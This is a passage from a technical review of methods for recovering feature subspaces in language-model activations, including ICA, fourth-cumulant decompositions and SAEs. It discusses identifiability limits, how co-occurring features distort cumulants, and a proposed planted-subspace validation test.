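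But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it doesn't measure R. If only one direction may be active at a time, covering a circle to within 5% of its radius takes 32 lines through the origin, and a tighter tolerance takes more. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this growth is unavoidable whenever fewer directions may be active than the feature has dimensions. They also show that the usual penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients favours extra directions even when two are enough. For a point at distance 1 from the origin, midway between two perpendicular directions, the penalty is 1.41 using those two and 1 using a direction of its own. In Mistral 7B, the main contributions to the months came from twelve SAE directions, compared with two of the learned groups.

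Identifying the subspaces also differs from finding which groups are active in a given vector. Dalili and Mahdavi cite a sufficient condition for the second task, $s < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$, where s is the number of active groups and μ is the largest inner product between unit vectors from different groups. With s = 20, μ must be below 0.026. But the Welch bound, a standard limit on how spread out vectors can be, implies that any 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions include a pair with an inner product of at least 0.032 in absolute value. So 4,096 groups cannot meet the condition at s = 20, and this worst-case guarantee cannot explain any success in decoding them.

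### Non-Gaussian directions

The most direct test of non-Gaussianity comes from ordinary ICA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that early studies found ICA no more interpretable than SAEs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) attributes this partly to poor implementations. Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. On raw GPT-2 activations with the usual stopping rule, the fit converged for 2 of 12 layers. When they divided each vector by its length and allowed a few unstable components, it converged for 10.

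Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. SAE directions were clearly non-Gaussian, and ICA components were even more so. One GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after" had a fourth cumulant of 298 times its squared variance. A feature with a single nonzero value would have this ratio if it were active on about 0.33% of tokens, a plausible rate for a common word. Annotators gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly chosen components.

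These results suggest that a layer contains many directions with usable fourth cumulants. They don't test the overcomplete model, because ICA returns at most d components. If there are more groups than dimensions, each component must still mix several groups, even when its strongest activations have an obvious theme.

### What co-occurrence does to the cumulant

Independence between groups is the assumption least likely to hold, because text about France tends to mention Paris, and a feature for a particular city can be on only when a feature for cities in general is on.

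Take two circle groups of radius one. The first, in coordinates 1 and 2, is on for 10% of tokens. The second, in coordinates 3 and 4, is on for half of those tokens and never otherwise, so it is on 5% of the time. Let the two angles be independent. With independent switches, $\kappa_{1133}$ would be zero. With the hierarchy, it is

$$\kappa_{1133} = \frac{P(\text{both on}) - 0.10 \times 0.05}{4} = \frac{0.05 - 0.005}{4} = 0.01125 .$$

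This is larger than the corresponding entries within the groups, which are $\kappa_{1122} = 0.01$ and $\kappa_{3344} \approx 0.0056$. The joint core has rank ten instead of six, so a correct algorithm reports one four-dimensional group. This is right by the definition of a group, because the two circles are dependent, but someone looking for two separate concepts would want two groups.

Mutual exclusion does much less harm to a cumulant method. If two groups are never on together, the cross term is $-p_1p_2/4$, which is about 0.2% of the within-group value when each group is on 0.1% of the time. So it hardly matters that a token is rarely both a weekday and a month.

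Weak co-occurrence can be more damaging than strong co-occurrence between a few pairs, because there are so many pairs. Return to the 10,000 circles in 768 dimensions, each on 1% of the time, and suppose that every pair is on together more often than chance by a fraction λ. Adding up the cross terms gives approximately

$$3\lambda\,(t^\top \Sigma t)^2$$

in the fourth cumulant of t · x, where Σ is the covariance matrix. The variance is 0.13 in every direction, so λ = 0.07 already makes this term as large as the contribution of a single circle, 0.0037. Such a small excess would show up as a varying number of active circles per token, with a standard deviation of 28 instead of 10 around an average of 100.

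A length that varies from token to token has the same effect. If x = cy, with a random scale c that is independent of y and satisfies E[c²] = 1, then λ is the variance of c². Lengths that vary by about 13% are enough to match λ = 0.07. Liu and Han normalize lengths because a few tokens have very large activations. Normalizing removes the shared scale, but it also makes every group depend slightly on all the others, because they are all divided by the same length.

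This contamination has a known form, so one can estimate λ as a single number and subtract the term. But real co-occurrence follows topics, so the remaining cross terms differ from pair to pair.

### Pairwise mean independence

The independence assumption can be weakened if there are exactly as many sources as sensors. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) requires only that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of any other. This condition, pairwise mean independence, allows the strengths of the sources to rise and fall together. It makes the fourth-cumulant entries $\kappa_{ijjj}$ with i ≠ j zero and leaves entries such as $\kappa_{iijj}$ free.

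Ribot and colleagues prove that an invertible A is then identifiable for sufficiently general sources. At order four, "sufficiently general" means that the sources' own fourth cumulants are all different once each source is scaled to variance one. They also prove that the conditions cannot be weakened in general. If a single one is dropped, so that one source's mean depends on one other source, no cumulant of order three or higher determines A for generic sources.

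Some language features plausibly meet the condition. Two circles that switch on together but have independent angles meet it, because each has mean zero whatever the other's value. Nonnegative features, such as those in an ordinary SAE, fail it. For example, if we replace each circle in the hierarchy above with a feature that equals 1 when on and 0 when off, the first feature has mean 0.1 overall but mean 1 whenever the second is on.

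In simulations with two sources and a million samples, standard ICA algorithms recovered mean-independent sources only when the sources were close to fully independent, while the new algorithm also recovered sources that were further from independence. But the number of random starting points it needed grew roughly as $10^{d-2}$ with the dimension $d$, which rules it out for a layer with hundreds of dimensions, even if its model fits the activations.

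Ribot and colleagues leave the case of more sources than sensors open. A short calculation shows that their condition is too weak there, at least for the fourth cumulant. Any three directions in the plane can be turned into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) by a change of basis and scale. The allowed entries $\kappa_{1111}$, $\kappa_{2222}$, $\kappa_{1122}$, $\kappa_{1123}$ and $\kappa_{1223}$ then contribute multiples of

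$$t_1^4,\quad t_2^4,\quad t_1^2t_2^2,\quad t_1^2t_2(t_1+t_2),\quad t_1t_2^2(t_1+t_2).$$

Together these produce every quartic in two variables, so every fourth cumulant of two sensors is compatible with every choice of three directions. The zero pattern also places no constraint on the fourth cumulant of d sensors with d + 1 or more sources in general position, because $t_i^2t_j(t_1 + \dots + t_d)$ supplies each missing term $t_i^3t_j$.

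A theorem for activations would therefore need a stronger restriction on how groups depend on each other. No published theorem seems to cover dependence between groups in the overcomplete case.

### Published uses on neural networks

Several projects use parts of this theory without decomposing a cumulant. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) learns a rotation that splits a representation into subspaces with low mutual information between them, and can keep splitting these until none separates further. This resembles independent subspace analysis. A rotation can't produce more dimensions than it starts with, so the method doesn't apply to overcomplete groups.

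The block-sparse models come closest to the sum model. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional contributions plus noise, which is the sum model with sparsity added. In the variant it studies, the only learned parameters are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, fitted by minimizing reconstruction error. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee uniqueness, and none of the theorems in the earlier sections applies directly to such a fit.

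Bhalla and colleagues group the directions of an SAE after it has been trained. They record which directions are on for each token and fit a model with one coupling for each pair of directions, holding the others fixed. This helps distinguish directions that describe the same feature from directions for concepts that merely appear in the same texts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They describe such grouping as a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

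Other work applies decompositions to weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) derives features from the weights of bilinear layers, and *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extracts sparse tensor cores from a three-layer image classifier, discarding about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into components according to the activation features they read and write. None of these papers decomposes an activation cumulant, and there seems to be no published block term decomposition of a language model's activations or weights.

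### A planted-subspace test

Before trusting a decomposition of real activations, a researcher can check whether the method recovers known subspaces from synthetic data. Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs this way by embedding 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and adding up a few of them per sample. An SAE with 512 directions captured the shapes best when it could use about four directions at a time. But if each shape takes the fewest dimensions it needs, the 48 shapes total only 120 dimensions, so their subspaces can be linearly independent. The test therefore provides little evidence about the overcomplete case.

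A harder version could use 150 random planes in 32 dimensions, each carrying a circle and active 5% of the time. This rate is higher than in a real layer, but it keeps seven or eight planes active per sample, so clustering can't solve the problem.

| Limit for planes in 32 dimensions | R |
|---|---|
| Groups fit side by side | 16 |
| De Lathauwer's condition, with K ≥ R covariances | 30 |
| Necessary condition for separating planes with FOOBI's equations | 139 |
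| Enough quadrics to isolate planes | 166 |
| Rank of the quadricovariance | 176 |
| Covariances, with K ≥ R | 465 |
| Fourth cumulant, generic cores | 739 |

The test then proceeds in stages.

1. Compute the exact cumulants from the planted planes and run the algorithm while raising R. Count a plane as found if every vector in it lies within, say, 10 degrees of a returned plane, and also count returned planes that match nothing. A method based on FOOBI's equations that fails at 40 planes has a numerical problem, because the algebra permits more. One that appears to work at 200 points to a mistake in the scoring.
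2. Replace the exact cumulants with estimates from n samples. The noise estimate from the previous section puts the minimum for 100 planes at about 40,000 samples, so a million is a sensible start.
3. Break the assumptions separately. Make some planes depend on others as in the hierarchy above, vary the overall length, use groups of different sizes, and give some signals a nonzero mean. Record whether groups merge, split or disappear.
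4. Add a circle in a known plane to real activation vectors, on for 1% of tokens. If the method finds it in a synthetic background but not in a real one with the same covariance, the real background violates an assumption that matters.
5. Run the method on real activations alone, once on each half of a corpus and once on a different corpus, such as source code instead of news. For comparison, run it on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance matrix and the same distribution of lengths.

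The run on real activations would support recovery if both halves and the second corpus gave the same subspaces for features that occur in all of them. The subspaces should also fit the sixth cumulant to within sampling error and include a plane that can be confirmed with labelled data, such as the weekday plane. The Gaussian comparison should give no stable subspaces.

If the halves disagree, that would mean that there are too few samples or that the decomposition isn't unique. If the halves agree but the corpora don't, the method is probably picking up which topics occur together in each corpus. Agreement across corpora doesn't rule this out, because some topics, such as France and Paris, occur together in most kinds of text. To test a particular association, the second corpus needs to be one where that association is absent. A single large block that never splits would suggest that dependence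 between groups has overwhelmed the signal.

### Covariance matrices from different kinds of text

Covariance matrices may be the more practical statistic because some kinds of dependence don't affect them. In the hierarchy of two circles, each angle is random whatever the other group does, so the cross-covariance is zero and the covariance matrix still splits into one block for each circle, although the fourth cumulant doesn't. A varying length only multiplies a condition's covariance matrix by a constant, which changes the strengths in that condition but not the subspaces.

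The two circles can then be separated if their strengths aren't proportional across domains. For example, rates of 10% and 5% in travel writing and 10% and 1% in financial news would be enough.

The matrices are also small. At d = 768, each takes up 1.2 megabytes in single precision and can be accumulated without storing any activations. At d = 4,096, a single fourth cumulant tensor would take up about 47 terabytes.

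The amount of text is a harder constraint. Suppose one of the 10,000 circles is active on 1% of tokens in one domain and 2% in another. It then contributes 0.005 to the difference between the two covariance matrices, and sampling error falls below that level at about 4.2 million tokens per domain. The large uniqueness bound needs at least as many domains as groups, and 10,000 domains of this size would take 42 billion tokens. Liu and Han cite 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, so this total is large but not unreasonable. A joint fit might need fewer tokens, because the planes are the same in every domain.

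Covariance matrices also contain cross terms when two features are only ever positive and tend to occur together, because such features are correlated. Mean-zero circles avoid this problem, but most features in a language model may not be like circles. A group's covariance can also change shape between domains, as with the weekday circle in business emails.

A further check, which requires many domains, is to test the model on a domain left out of the fit. If the model has 10,000 planes, that domain's covariance matrix should be a combination of the fitted blocks with non-negative weights, apart from noise and sampling error. These blocks span about 3% of the space of symmetric 768 × 768 matrices, so a model with the wrong structure would be unlikely to pass by chance.
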